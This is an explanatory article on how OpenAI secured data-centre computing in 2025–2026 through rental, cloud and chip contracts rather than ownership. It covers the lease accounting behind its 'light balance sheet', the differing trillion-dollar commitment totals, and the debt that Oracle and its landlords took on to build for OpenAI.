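# OpenAI's "light balance sheet": renting computing power and the AI bubble debate, 2025–2026

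## Owning, leasing and renting computing power: the accounting

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, sells subscriptions to the chatbot and charges businesses and software developers to use its AI models. Training and running the models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and the data centres that house them take years to plan and build, so OpenAI has to secure capacity long before it knows how much it will sell. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026) that the company handles this risk by "keeping the balance sheet light, partnering rather than owning", under flexible contracts.

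By then investors had been arguing for months about an AI bubble, a period in which prices or investment exceed what later income can justify and then fall sharply. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on one date. OpenAI's could be light because the company had promised to pay little, or because its promises were not recorded there.

### Own, lease or buy as a service

Builders measure data centres by electrical power, usually in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. A company that wants a gigawatt of computing can buy the buildings and chips, lease them, or pay a supplier that runs the machines and sells the computing as a service. *US GAAP Considerations for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm EisnerAmper, explains that a different part of the US accounting rules covers each route.

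Buying lasting assets such as buildings and chips is capital expenditure. The buyer records them at cost and spreads that cost over their working lives as depreciation. If it borrowed the money, it also records the loan as debt.

When a lease begins, the tenant records an asset (the right to use the property) and a lease liability. The liability is the present value of the future rent, or the rent discounted for the interest the tenant could earn or save before each payment is due. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the US rules, introduced this treatment in 2016, mainly to address concerns about off-balance-sheet financing, according to Deloitte's *FASB's New Standard Brings Most Leases Onto the Balance Sheet*. The liability from an operating lease, the kind closest to ordinary renting, still does not count as debt under US rules, so it does not affect loan agreements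 that cap a borrower's debt, according to Compliance Week (2020). The rating agency Moody's, however, adds leases to debt in its own calculations.

A service contract adds no asset or liability to the customer's balance sheet at signing. The customer records the fees as an expense while it uses the service. EisnerAmper describes service contracts as the most common way for companies to get data-centre space.

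### When a contract is a lease

A contract is a lease if it gives the customer control of an identified asset, whatever the contract is called. Deloitte's *3.2 Definition of a Lease* breaks this test into three conditions: the contract must depend on an identified asset, the customer must have the right to substantially all the economic benefits from using it, and the customer must have the right to direct its use. A contract that fails any of these conditions is a service contract.

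The first part of the test is whether the contract identifies an asset. Under Deloitte's *3.3 Identified Asset*, a contract for one server with a stated serial number does so explicitly. A contract for any of the supplier's servers that meet a specification does not, but it may identify an asset implicitly if the supplier has only one server farm that fits. Part of a larger asset counts if it is physically distinct, like one floor of a building, or makes up nearly all of the asset's capacity. Deloitte sets that threshold at 90%, so a customer with 93% of a pipeline's capacity has an identified asset, but one with 26% does not. By the same reasoning, a customer that takes all of a named data centre passes this part of the test, unless the supplier has a real ability to substitute another site. A customer that buys computing power from anywhere in a supplier's fleet probably does not pass.

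Control is harder to judge. Under the older rules, a customer could have a lease by taking all of an asset's output, if the contract set the price in a particular way. The current standard also requires power over how the asset runs. Deloitte's *3.4 Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset* describes a utility that buys all the electricity from a gas-fired plant for five years and pays $300,000 a month just to reserve it. This may not be a lease, because the utility accepts whatever the plant produces. If the utility could decide when and how much the plant generates, it could be one. An AI company that chooses what runs on a particular block of chips, and when, seems to have much of this power even if the supplier's staff look after the machines.

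Deloitte names cloud computing among the ambiguous cases, and companies account for it differently. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) reported that PayPal, a payment company, includes data centres in its leases, while Block, another payment company, classified the cost of similar third-party facilities as a product development expense. By May 2026, accountants at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, were receiving many questions about data-centre financing, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026). An outsider usually cannot tell which treatment is right without reading the contract.

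### Leases that have not begun

Even a contract that is plainly a lease stays off the balance sheet at first. Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement* distinguishes inception, when the parties agree binding terms, from commencement, when the landlord makes the asset available. The tenant records nothing between the two dates because it cannot yet use the asset, but it must describe any significant lease in the notes to its accounts. The gap may be a few months for a shop, but it can be two or three years for a data centre still under construction.

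The sums in that gap are now very large. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) used filings for the end of 2025 to add up the future rent that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had promised. The total was $969 billion, of which $662 billion was for leases that had not begun, a figure also reported in *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The $662 billion equals 113% of the five companies' existing debt as Moody's measures it, although this comparison somewhat overstates the eventual effect because the rent figures are not present values. Oracle alone had $260 billion of leases that had not begun on 31 May 2026, according to a company filing quoted by Hudson Labs.

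Even after a lease begins, the balance sheet may not show its full cost. The liability includes rent for a renewal period only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew, and few companies can be certain what chips they will need in the 2030s. Moody's gives the example of Meta, which signed four-year leases on a campus that opens in 2029, with about $12.3 billion of rent and options to stay for up to 20 years. Meta also promised, subject to conditions, to pay the difference if it leaves and the property is worth less than an agreed value, which starts at about $28 billion. It recorded no liability for that promise at the end of 2025 because it did not consider a payment probable.

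### Promises to buy a service

A purchase commitment is a signed promise to buy goods or services later. Under the accounting definition in Deloitte's *2.2 Scope*, a commitment is firm only if it sets the terms, including price and timing, and carries a penalty for backing out large enough to make performance probable. One such penalty is the fixed payment in a take-or-pay contract, which the customer owes every period whether or not it takes delivery. A buyer of computing power under such a contract pays for the agreed capacity even if the machines stand idle.

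Companies normally disclose these commitments in the notes and do not count them as debt, because neither side has performed yet. The supplier owes computing, the customer owes payment, and the two obligations offset each other until delivery. Deloitte's *Chapter 2 — Loss Contingencies and Commitments* lists what the notes must show for long-term commitments that helped a supplier finance its facilities: the nature and term of the deal, the fixed amount in total and, where the company can determine it, for each of the next five years, and purchases to date. If the computing becomes worth less than the remaining payments, the customer generally should still not record the expected loss in advance, because no rule for this type of contract provides for it.

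### Measuring a year's results

Operating loss is how much a business's running costs exceed its revenue, before financing items and one-off revaluations. Cash burn, or negative free cash flow, is how much a company's cash spending, including capital expenditure, exceeds the cash it takes in, excluding money raised from lenders or shareholders. The two can differ widely for a company that builds its own data centres. A $50 billion purchase adds $50 billion to cash burn as the company pays for it, but it lowers the operating result only gradually, through depreciation. Rent affects both at about the same pace. So renting reduces early cash burn as well as the size of the balance sheet.

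Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a growing company, it exceeds the revenue of the past twelve months. If a company's monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, its annualized revenue at the end of the year is $24 billion, but its revenue for the year is about $18 billion.

### One gigawatt, paid for in three ways

The following example is hypothetical. It uses OpenAI's own estimate that a gigawatt of computing power costs about $50 billion, which the Financial Times reported in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Computing Deals Pass Trillion Dollar Mark*. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore attributes the same figure to internal estimates. The example assumes that the $50 billion covers both the buildings and the chips.

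In the first case, the company borrows the whole $50 billion at an assumed 8% and repays it in five equal yearly instalments of $12.5 billion. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion a year, based on the power price and usage rates in a cost model by the research group Epoch AI. The example leaves out other running costs for simplicity.

In the second case the company rents the gigawatt for five years on take-or-pay terms, as a service. The rent is $13 billion a year, roughly the price per gigawatt implied by Fortune's (2025) report of a deal with Oracle for up to 4.5 GW at more than $300 billion over five years. In the third case the company can give up any part of the capacity at the end of each year without penalty. The supplier charges an assumed $15 billion a year because it bears that risk.

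Planned revenue from the gigawatt is $20 billion a year. This is generous, because Friar's figures for 2025 (more than $20 billion of annualized revenue on about 1.9 GW) imply a little over half as much per gigawatt. Revenue then comes in 40% below plan, at $12 billion.

| | Bought with a loan | Rented, take-or-pay | Rented, cancellable yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets recorded at the start | $50bn | none | none |
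| Debt recorded at the start | $50bn | none | none |
| Fixed payments promised at the start | $62.6bn | $65bn | $15bn |
| Yearly cash cost | $13.1bn | $13bn | $15bn |
| Yearly surplus if revenue meets the plan | $6.9bn | $7bn | $5bn |
| First-year result if revenue is 40% short | –$1.1bn | –$1bn | –$3bn |
| Second-year result if revenue stays 40% short | –$1.1bn | –$1bn | +$3bn |
| Fixed payments left after the first year | $50.1bn | $52bn | none, unless renewed |

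The second-year gain in the last column comes from handing back 40% of the capacity, which cuts the rent to $9 billion. This gain depends on the remaining 0.6 GW being enough to serve all the actual customers. The supplier bears the cost of the idle 0.4 GW, and a supplier that has borrowed to build may refuse such terms at any reasonable price.

The owner is in a somewhat better position than its first column suggests. It can sell the data centre or pledge it for another loan, although a buyer might pay little if demand for AI had fallen everywhere. Moody's notes that a tenant can do neither with a leased site. A customer buying a service can't do so either. The owner's cost depends heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a typical gigawatt that a large US cloud company owns and operates at about $8.5 billion. That rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment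 lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The five-year loan in the example pays off the buildings much faster than they wear out.

The take-or-pay customer reports no debt before or after the shortfall. It discloses its $52 billion of remaining payments in the notes and records the losses one year at a time. If the same contract met the test for a lease, the payments would be the same, but the company would record a liability on the first day. With all the rent counted as payment for the lease and discounted at the same 8%, that liability would be about $52 billion, slightly more than the loan in the first column.

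Moving from ownership to a take-or-pay contract therefore removes $50 billion of recorded debt but leaves the company with about as much to pay. The obligation is lower only if the company can cancel the contract. Friar's phrase "light balance sheet" refers to recorded debt, while her claim about flexible contracts might refer to the obligation, depending on what the contracts allow. A right to switch chips, for example, is useful when technology changes but does not let a customer stop paying.

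Exit fees matter for the same reason. The US disclosure rule treats a contract as noncancellable if the penalty for leaving is so large that the customer seems reasonably sure to stay. If the take-or-pay customer could leave after the first year by paying half the remaining rent, it would still owe $26 billion, or two years' rent, for computing it would never use.

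## The supply contracts OpenAI signed in 2025

At the start of 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI since 2019. By the end of the year, OpenAI had announced large arrangements with seven suppliers, and estimates of their combined value ranged from about $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. The arrangements included signed contracts for cloud services, preliminary agreements, and contracts that committed OpenAI to only a small part of the announced quantity.

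### Microsoft loosens its hold

Microsoft (2025) announced new terms with OpenAI on 21 January. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another supplier only if Microsoft declined to provide the capacity itself. Microsoft also agreed to let OpenAI build additional capacity, mainly for research and training models. OpenAI in turn made a new commitment to Azure, which Microsoft called large without giving a figure.

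Much of the older relationship was set to continue until 2030. Microsoft kept its rights to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, the two companies continued to share revenue, and Azure remained the only cloud to offer OpenAI's API, which software developers pay to use to access the models.

A right of first refusal is weaker than exclusivity, but it can still deter competitors, because another supplier might spend months finding land and power for a proposal and then lose the business to Microsoft. OpenAI signed its contracts with CoreWeave and Oracle while Microsoft still held this right, which lasted until late October 2025.

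On the same day in January, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. *Tech heavyweights to invest $500 billion in new US AI mega-project* (Wooden, 2025) reported that the first shareholders would be OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. This was an early version of what Friar later called partnering, although OpenAI would also contribute some of the money.

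Stargate was an investment plan that did not commit OpenAI to buy a stated amount of computing power. OpenAI later used the name for sites it developed with Oracle and others, so adding Stargate's $500 billion to the Oracle contract counts some of the same data centres twice.

### CoreWeave and Oracle

OpenAI signed its first big contract of the year in March with CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing on Nvidia's chips. The contract was worth up to $11.9 billion over five years, and OpenAI took a $350 million stake in CoreWeave as it listed its shares, according to Converge Digest. *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025) reported that OpenAI agreed in May to pay CoreWeave up to $4 billion more through 2029. A further $6.5 billion in September brought the total to about $22.4 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025). None of these figures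 came with a capacity in gigawatts.

According to CoreWeave's disclosure to investors, which TipRanks reproduced, OpenAI reserves capacity by placing orders and has committed to pay up to $11.9 billion through October 2030 and up to $4 billion through April 2029. OpenAI has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity and keeps it available, so CoreWeave, which owns the machines, bears the risk of delay. Once the capacity is running, OpenAI bears the risk of having too few customers. CoreWeave describes its long-term contracts in general as take-or-pay.

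The Oracle contract was more than ten times as large. In July, OpenAI and Oracle announced that they would develop up to 4.5 GW of additional Stargate capacity. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years, starting in 2027. OpenAI then put the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years. That averages about $60 billion a year, or about three times the annualized revenue of just over $20 billion that Friar gave for the end of 2025.

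Oracle buys and runs the chips, partly in buildings it rents from developers, and has borrowed heavily to do so. The full contract is not public, but it appears from Oracle's accounts to be binding. Oracle's backlog of signed but undelivered sales rose from $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion at the end of August. Accounting rules allow a supplier to include only enforceable contracts in that figure, and only if it judges that the customer will probably pay.

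It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have to record the Oracle contract as a lease. Several Stargate sites are large campuses built for OpenAI's use and could count as identified assets, so it may depend on how much control the contract gives OpenAI.

### Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent

On 22 September Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent with OpenAI, a preliminary agreement that is usually not binding. OpenAI (2025) announced plans for at least 10 GW of data centres with Nvidia's systems, with the first gigawatt to start up in the second half of 2026. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed".

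According to a person close to OpenAI cited in RTÉ's *Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI*, the companies would first sign a definitive agreement for OpenAI to buy Nvidia's systems. Nvidia would then invest an initial $10 billion in return for non-voting shares, and OpenAI could spend that cash on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would invest more as OpenAI installed more capacity. The total investment would average $10 billion for each of the 10 GW.

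Nvidia's money would cover only part of the cost. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), in November, chief executive Jensen Huang estimated that Nvidia's products account for about $30 billion of the cost of each gigawatt built with its Blackwell chips. He said the figure was probably higher for the newer Rubin generation, which OpenAI was to receive. The table below combines his Blackwell figure with OpenAI's estimate of $50 billion for a complete gigawatt.

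| | One gigawatt | Ten gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the data centres | $50bn | $500bn |
| Of which Nvidia's products | $30bn | $300bn |
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | $10bn | $100bn |
| Left for OpenAI, its partners and lenders to find | $40bn | $400bn |

For OpenAI, the investment would work much like a discount of up to a third on Nvidia's products in exchange for OpenAI shares. At OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at the time, $10 billion would buy about 2% of the company. The whole $100 billion would buy about a sixth, or less if OpenAI's valuation rose between instalments.

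Nvidia could afford such terms because its chips are very profitable. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025. At that margin, $30 billion of sales would leave about $22 billion, more than twice the $10 billion Nvidia would invest, and it would also hold the shares. Critics called this circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys from the supplier. Their concern is strongest for the part of Nvidia's sales under the deal that its own investment could fund, which is up to a third, while the other two-thirds would have to be paid for with money from elsewhere.

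The companies had expected to settle the details within weeks, but they signed no definitive agreement in 2025. In its report for the quarter to 26 October, Nvidia told investors that it had "committed" to invest $5 billion in the chipmaker Intel, but described the OpenAI letter as only "an opportunity to invest", with no assurance that any of its planned investments would go ahead. *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed on 2 December that the agreement was still unfinished. Kress added that the roughly $500 billion of demand Nvidia expected for its two newest chip generations in 2025 and 2026 did not include this deal. In February 2026, Huang told reporters that the investment "was never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s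 Huang Says* (2026).

Meanwhile OpenAI continued to use Nvidia's chips through cloud companies. Kress named Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave on the November call, and said that Nvidia would also help OpenAI build its own infrastructure. By December, according to Roytburg, she was saying that OpenAI "does want to go direct". Buying directly would save OpenAI the cloud companies' profit margin, but it would make OpenAI's balance sheet heavier unless another company bought the chips and rented them out.

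### AMD's share warrant

Two weeks after the Nvidia announcement, OpenAI signed a contract with AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips. As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The full amount, about a tenth of AMD, would cost OpenAI $1.6 million.

AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the SEC, includes the warrant itself. OpenAI earns the shares in instalments as it takes delivery of AMD's chips. The first instalment comes with the first gigawatt, and OpenAI receives all 160 million shares only after purchases of 6 GW. AMD's share price must also reach a target for each instalment, rising to $600 for the last one, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones for deploying the chips. OpenAI loses any shares it has not earned by 5 October 2030, and AMD can cancel them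 sooner if it ends the supply contract for cause.

If OpenAI met every condition and AMD's shares stood at $600, the warrant would be worth:

160 million × ($600 – $0.01) ≈ $96 billion

AMD's shares traded at about $165 just before the announcement, so this would require the price to more than triple. The $96 billion also assumes that OpenAI keeps every share until the last target. AMD blacked out the actual schedule in its filing, but suppose there are six equal instalments, with price targets rising evenly from $200 to $600, and OpenAI sells each instalment as soon as the share price reaches its target. OpenAI would then collect $64 billion, at an average price of $400 a share.

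The two companies agreed to treat the warrant for tax purposes as a discount on the chips. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, since each new share reduces their portion of the company. They may accept that readily if the share price has more than tripled. In February 2026, AMD gave Meta a warrant with nearly identical terms, according to Boardroom Alpha.

The AMD contract commits OpenAI to buy only the first gigawatt of chips, much less than the announcement suggested. OpenAI can decide later whether to buy the other five, and the warrant gives it an incentive to do so. Third parties, defined in the contract as authorized purchasers, can also buy the chips in OpenAI's place. A cloud company could buy a gigawatt of chips, carry them on its own balance sheet and rent them to OpenAI, and OpenAI would still earn the shares. Friar signed the warrant for OpenAI. Three months later she wrote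 about partnering and flexible contracts, and on these points the AMD contract fits her description well.

Nvidia and AMD would support OpenAI least in a downturn. If demand for AI fell and OpenAI stopped after 3 GW, Nvidia's plan would provide roughly $30 billion of the $100 billion. OpenAI could also miss out on AMD shares even after buying enough chips to qualify for them, because the contract also sets targets for AMD's share price, which would probably not be met. OpenAI would then have less help from its suppliers in paying for its remaining commitments.

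### Broadcom, Microsoft and Amazon

OpenAI had also been designing its own chip with Broadcom, a company that helps large customers develop custom chips. On 13 October the two announced plans for 10 GW of these chips, with installation to begin in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. OpenAI would design the chips, and Broadcom would develop and supply them in complete racks with its networking equipment. The racks would go into both OpenAI's own facilities and its partners' data centres, which leaves it unclear who would own them. The companies did not publish a price. They had signed a term sheet, a summary of the main terms that normally comes before a full contract.

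The agreement with Microsoft on 28 October was firmer, and OpenAI (2025) called the new terms a "definitive agreement". OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Microsoft owns or rents the data centres, and OpenAI pays for the service. The agreement was part of a restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%.

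The companies did not publish the capacity, yearly payments or end date of the $250 billion contract. Spread evenly, it would cost OpenAI $50 billion a year over five years or $25 billion a year over ten. Microsoft has treated the contract as a firm sale. In January 2026 it attributed about 45% of its $625 billion commercial contract backlog, or roughly $280 billion, to OpenAI.

On 3 November, within a week of gaining this freedom, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business and Azure's largest competitor. The contract averages about $5.4 billion a year over seven years. OpenAI began using Amazon's existing data centres immediately, and Amazon aimed to have all the agreed capacity ready by the end of 2026. Amazon owns the equipment, which includes hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. A later amendment to the Microsoft agreement kept Microsoft as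 OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", a much weaker position than it held at the start of 2025.

The table gives the terms as they stood at the end of 2025. OpenAI and its suppliers changed several of them in 2026.

| Supplier | Amount | Capacity | Period | Owner of the equipment | Start of payment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4bn | Not published | To October 2030 for the largest part | CoreWeave | On delivery | Signed |
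| Oracle | About $300bn | Up to 4.5 GW | About 5 years | Oracle | 2027, according to press reports | Signed |
| Nvidia | Up to $100bn, paid to OpenAI | At least 10 GW | From late 2026, no end date | Not settled | Not settled | Letter of intent |
| AMD | Not published | 6 GW | Warrant ends October 2030 | OpenAI or a third party | Not published | Binding for 1 GW |
| Broadcom | Not published | 10 GW | Late 2026 to end of 2029 | Not settled | Not published | Term sheet |
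| Microsoft | $250bn | Not published | Not published | Microsoft | Not published | Signed |
| Amazon | $38bn | Not published | 7 years | Amazon | November 2025 | Signed |

### Why the totals differ

Three of the seven suppliers published no price for what OpenAI would buy, so any total depends on estimates of those prices. The best-known totals are based on different methods of estimating them.

The lowest figure, about $1 trillion, comes from the Financial Times in early October 2025. The newspaper counted more than 20 GW of planned capacity and multiplied it by OpenAI's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt. The Nvidia, AMD and Oracle announcements total 20.5 GW, or $1.03 trillion. The newspaper's figure is an estimate of what the data centres would cost to build, whoever pays for them, and it predates the announcements with Broadcom and Amazon and the $250 billion Azure contract.

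Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, estimated the total at $1.15 trillion in November by adding up an amount for each supplier. He used the announced values for Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion), Amazon ($38 billion) and CoreWeave ($22 billion). To these he added $350 billion for Broadcom, $100 billion for Nvidia and $90 billion for AMD.

Those last three amounts are much less certain. The Broadcom figure implies $35 billion per gigawatt for chips that have no published price. The Nvidia figure equals the amount Nvidia might invest in OpenAI, rather than what OpenAI would spend. OpenAI's purchases from Nvidia could be several times larger if the full plan went ahead, or zero if it did not. The AMD figure implies $15 billion per gigawatt and includes the 5 GW that OpenAI was not obliged to buy. It is also less than the $96 billion that the warrant could be worth at its top price,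 so AMD would in effect be giving its chips away. AMD's true price per gigawatt is probably higher, given Huang's estimate of about $30 billion for Nvidia's products.

The $1.4 trillion figure came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 28 October he described commitments for a little over 30 GW, with a total cost of ownership of about $1.4 trillion. Total cost of ownership normally includes running costs such as electricity as well as construction. On 6 November he wrote of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, an average of $175 billion a year.

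OpenAI did not publish a list of what the $1.4 trillion contains, but it may have reached the figure by adding Oracle's 4.5 GW, Nvidia's 10, AMD's 6 and Broadcom's 10. These total 30.5 GW, very close to Altman's number, and imply a cost of about $46 billion per gigawatt, near OpenAI's usual estimate. If so, about 25 GW, or roughly four-fifths of the capacity behind the "commitments", was not yet binding, because it came from the Nvidia letter, the Broadcom term sheet and the optional part of the AMD contract. The match could be a coincidence, since Altman may have counted some capacity from Microsoft and the other cloud companies and left out part of the chip deals.

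The cloud and chip agreements may also overlap. Chips need a building and a power supply, and the chip announcements mostly did not say where the chips would be installed. If Oracle bought AMD's chips and rented them to OpenAI under the $300 billion contract, a total like Tunguz's would count the same machines under both Oracle and AMD. Outsiders can't tell how much double counting there is.

A better estimate of what OpenAI had promised to pay is between $625 billion and $640 billion, a little under half of Altman's figure. The signed contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave come to about $610 billion. A binding order for one gigawatt of AMD chips adds $15 billion at Tunguz's price, or about $30 billion if AMD's chips cost as much as Nvidia's. Even this total could be too high, because the CoreWeave amounts are maximums and the exit terms of the largest contracts are not public.

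## How suppliers borrowed to build for OpenAI

OpenAI generally pays for computing power once it can use it, so its suppliers must first pay for the land, buildings and chips, often with borrowed money. According to *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* (2026), in the capital-markets magazine IFR, OpenAI's deals left suppliers to raise the financing upfront while OpenAI was "largely off the hook". Oracle and the developers that build for it owe most of the debt.

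### From the banks to OpenAI

Vantage Data Centers is building two campuses, in Texas and Wisconsin, which Oracle is to lease and use for OpenAI. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that banks were arranging $38 billion of loans, with $23.25 billion for the Texas campus and $14.75 billion for the Wisconsin one. Lenders had committed the full amount by January 2026, and IFR called it the largest project finance loan in history. JPMorgan Chase and Mitsubishi UFJ led the deal, and by April less than $1 billion remained to be sold to other lenders, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle's AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines*.

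In project finance, a separate company owns the project and borrows to build it. Lenders rely on that company's income and assets, and usually have little claim on the developer's other property. The Vantage loans are senior and secured, so the lenders have priority for repayment and a claim on the campuses if the borrower defaults.

| | Pays for | Source of the money | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
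| Banks and other lenders | The $38bn of loans | Their own funds | Interest and repayments |
| Vantage's project companies | Land and buildings | The loans and the owners' capital | Rent from Oracle |
| Oracle | Rent, chips and electricity | Bonds, share sales and customers | Fees from OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Oracle's fees | Its customers and investors | Computing power |

Oracle has similar arrangements elsewhere. About 20 banks lent roughly $18 billion for a campus in New Mexico, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). An Oracle fact sheet (2025) lists New Mexico among the Stargate sites the company planned with OpenAI.

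These project loans are not debts of OpenAI or Oracle. But Oracle's future rent should repay them, so adding them to Oracle's lease commitments would count much of the same money twice.

### Who loses first

If OpenAI pays late, Oracle still has to pay its landlords, bondholders and electricity companies. At the end of May 2026, it had $31.9 billion in cash and securities (Oracle (2026)) and an unused credit line of $10 billion. OpenAI's contract averages $5 billion a month over its life, so six months of missed payments at that rate would total $30 billion, nearly all of Oracle's cash and securities, which it also needs for construction.

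If OpenAI left for good, Oracle's ordinary shareholders would take the first losses, followed by its preferred shareholders and then its bondholders, whose bonds are unsecured. Bondholders would lose money only if Oracle as a whole could not pay, and it has an older business to support it. Customers paid Oracle $19.8 billion for software support in the last financial year, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*.

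Vantage's owners and lenders are less directly exposed to OpenAI because they depend on Oracle's rent. Once the leases have begun, they should lose money only if Oracle stops paying, and the owners would lose first. Suppose the project company borrowed $8 billion to build a $10 billion campus, then sold it for $7 billion after Oracle left. The owners would lose their whole $2 billion and the lenders $1 billion. Before a lease begins, the owners and lenders also bear much of the risk of delays and cost overruns.

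Oracle guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's borrowing, due in September 2026, so it would have owed the lenders that money if the landlord had defaulted.

Investors have become more worried about both Oracle and its landlords. The New Mexico loan traded at about 90 cents on the dollar in November 2026, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a long critique of Oracle's credit ratings. Insurance against an Oracle default cost about 3% of the insured debt per year, up from less than 0.6% a year earlier. If bondholders recover 40% of their money after a default, as is commonly assumed, that price implies roughly a 5% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers also charge extra for taking the risk.

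### Oracle's borrowing

Oracle's borrowings rose by 40%, from $92.6 billion at the end of May 2025 to $129.5 billion a year later. Its operations produced $32 billion of cash in that time, but it spent $55.7 billion on data centres and other lasting assets. It covered the gap mainly by selling $43 billion of bonds and $5 billion of preferred shares.

Its commitments for leases that had not yet begun grew faster, from $100 billion to $248 billion in the three months to November 2025, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. They reached $288 billion by the end of August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). These commitments are in addition to the $37.9 billion of lease liabilities that Oracle had recorded in May.

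| | 30 November 2025 | 31 May 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowings | About $108bn | $129.5bn | About $135bn (Dubitsky) |
| Leases not yet begun | $248bn | $260bn | $288bn |
| Contract backlog | $523bn | $638bn | $664bn |

In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle sold $20 billion of new ordinary shares, which strengthened its finances without adding debt (Oracle, 2026). Its free cash flow was negative by about $5 billion, and would have been negative by about $17 billion without $11.4 billion in customer prepayments. Dubitsky objects to counting prepayments as operating cash, since Oracle itself accounts for them as a form of borrowing. Oracle owes customers computing in return, but it doesn't have to repay the money as long as it delivers.

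By January 2026, some bond investors were suing Oracle, according to IFR. Oracle had sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and it sold another $25 billion in February 2026. Between the two sales, the rate on its new 30-year bonds rose from 5.95% to 6.70%, though general interest rates may account for some of the increase. At the higher rate, the 30-year bond from September would be worth about 90 cents on the dollar, leaving its holders with a loss on paper.

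The rating agency S&P responded in July 2026 by cutting Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Quirke (2026) reported in *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* that S&P had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest and now expected it to burn about $42 billion of cash in the financial year to May 2027, nearly double the earlier forecast. S&P also called OpenAI a key credit risk. Another cut would force some institutions to sell Oracle's bonds because their rules allow only investment-grade debt, according to Dong Jing (董静) of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

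Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor, argues in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (2026) that S&P was too generous. He notes that S&P had said Oracle's finances were not currently investment-grade. S&P kept the rating because it expects the AI business to produce cash later, yet it forecasts negative free cash flow through 2027 and has little confidence in its forecasts after that. Koharki is right that the rating depends on a forecast, but Oracle has since sold the $20 billion of shares, and S&P had counted on share sales to help stabilise Oracle's finances. S&P still rated Oracle investment grade in November, according to Dubitsky.

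### Fifteen-year leases and a five-year contract

Oracle's leases that had not begun in May run for 15 to 19 years, while OpenAI's contract runs for about five. Oracle warns in its annual report that its leases "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts". If customers do not renew, Oracle may be unable to find new ones on acceptable terms. About 70% of its borrowings fall due after May 2031, near or after the end of OpenAI's contract.

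A rough estimate shows the size of the gap. If half of the $260 billion of leases serve OpenAI, in line with S&P's estimate of OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog, and the rent is level over 17 years, Oracle would pay $7.6 billion a year for OpenAI's buildings. The chips for 4.5 GW would cost $135 billion at Huang's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, and the electricity would cost about $2.7 billion a year at Epoch AI's figure. The estimate assumes that all the capacity opens at once and that Oracle buys all the chips. It leaves out interest, staff and tax.

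| | OpenAI stays five years | OpenAI stops paying after two |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from OpenAI | $300bn | $120bn |
| Rent paid | –$38bn | –$15bn |
| Chips | –$135bn | –$135bn |
| Electricity | –$14bn | –$5bn |
| Surplus or deficit | +$113bn | –$36bn |
| Rent still to pay | $92bn | $115bn |

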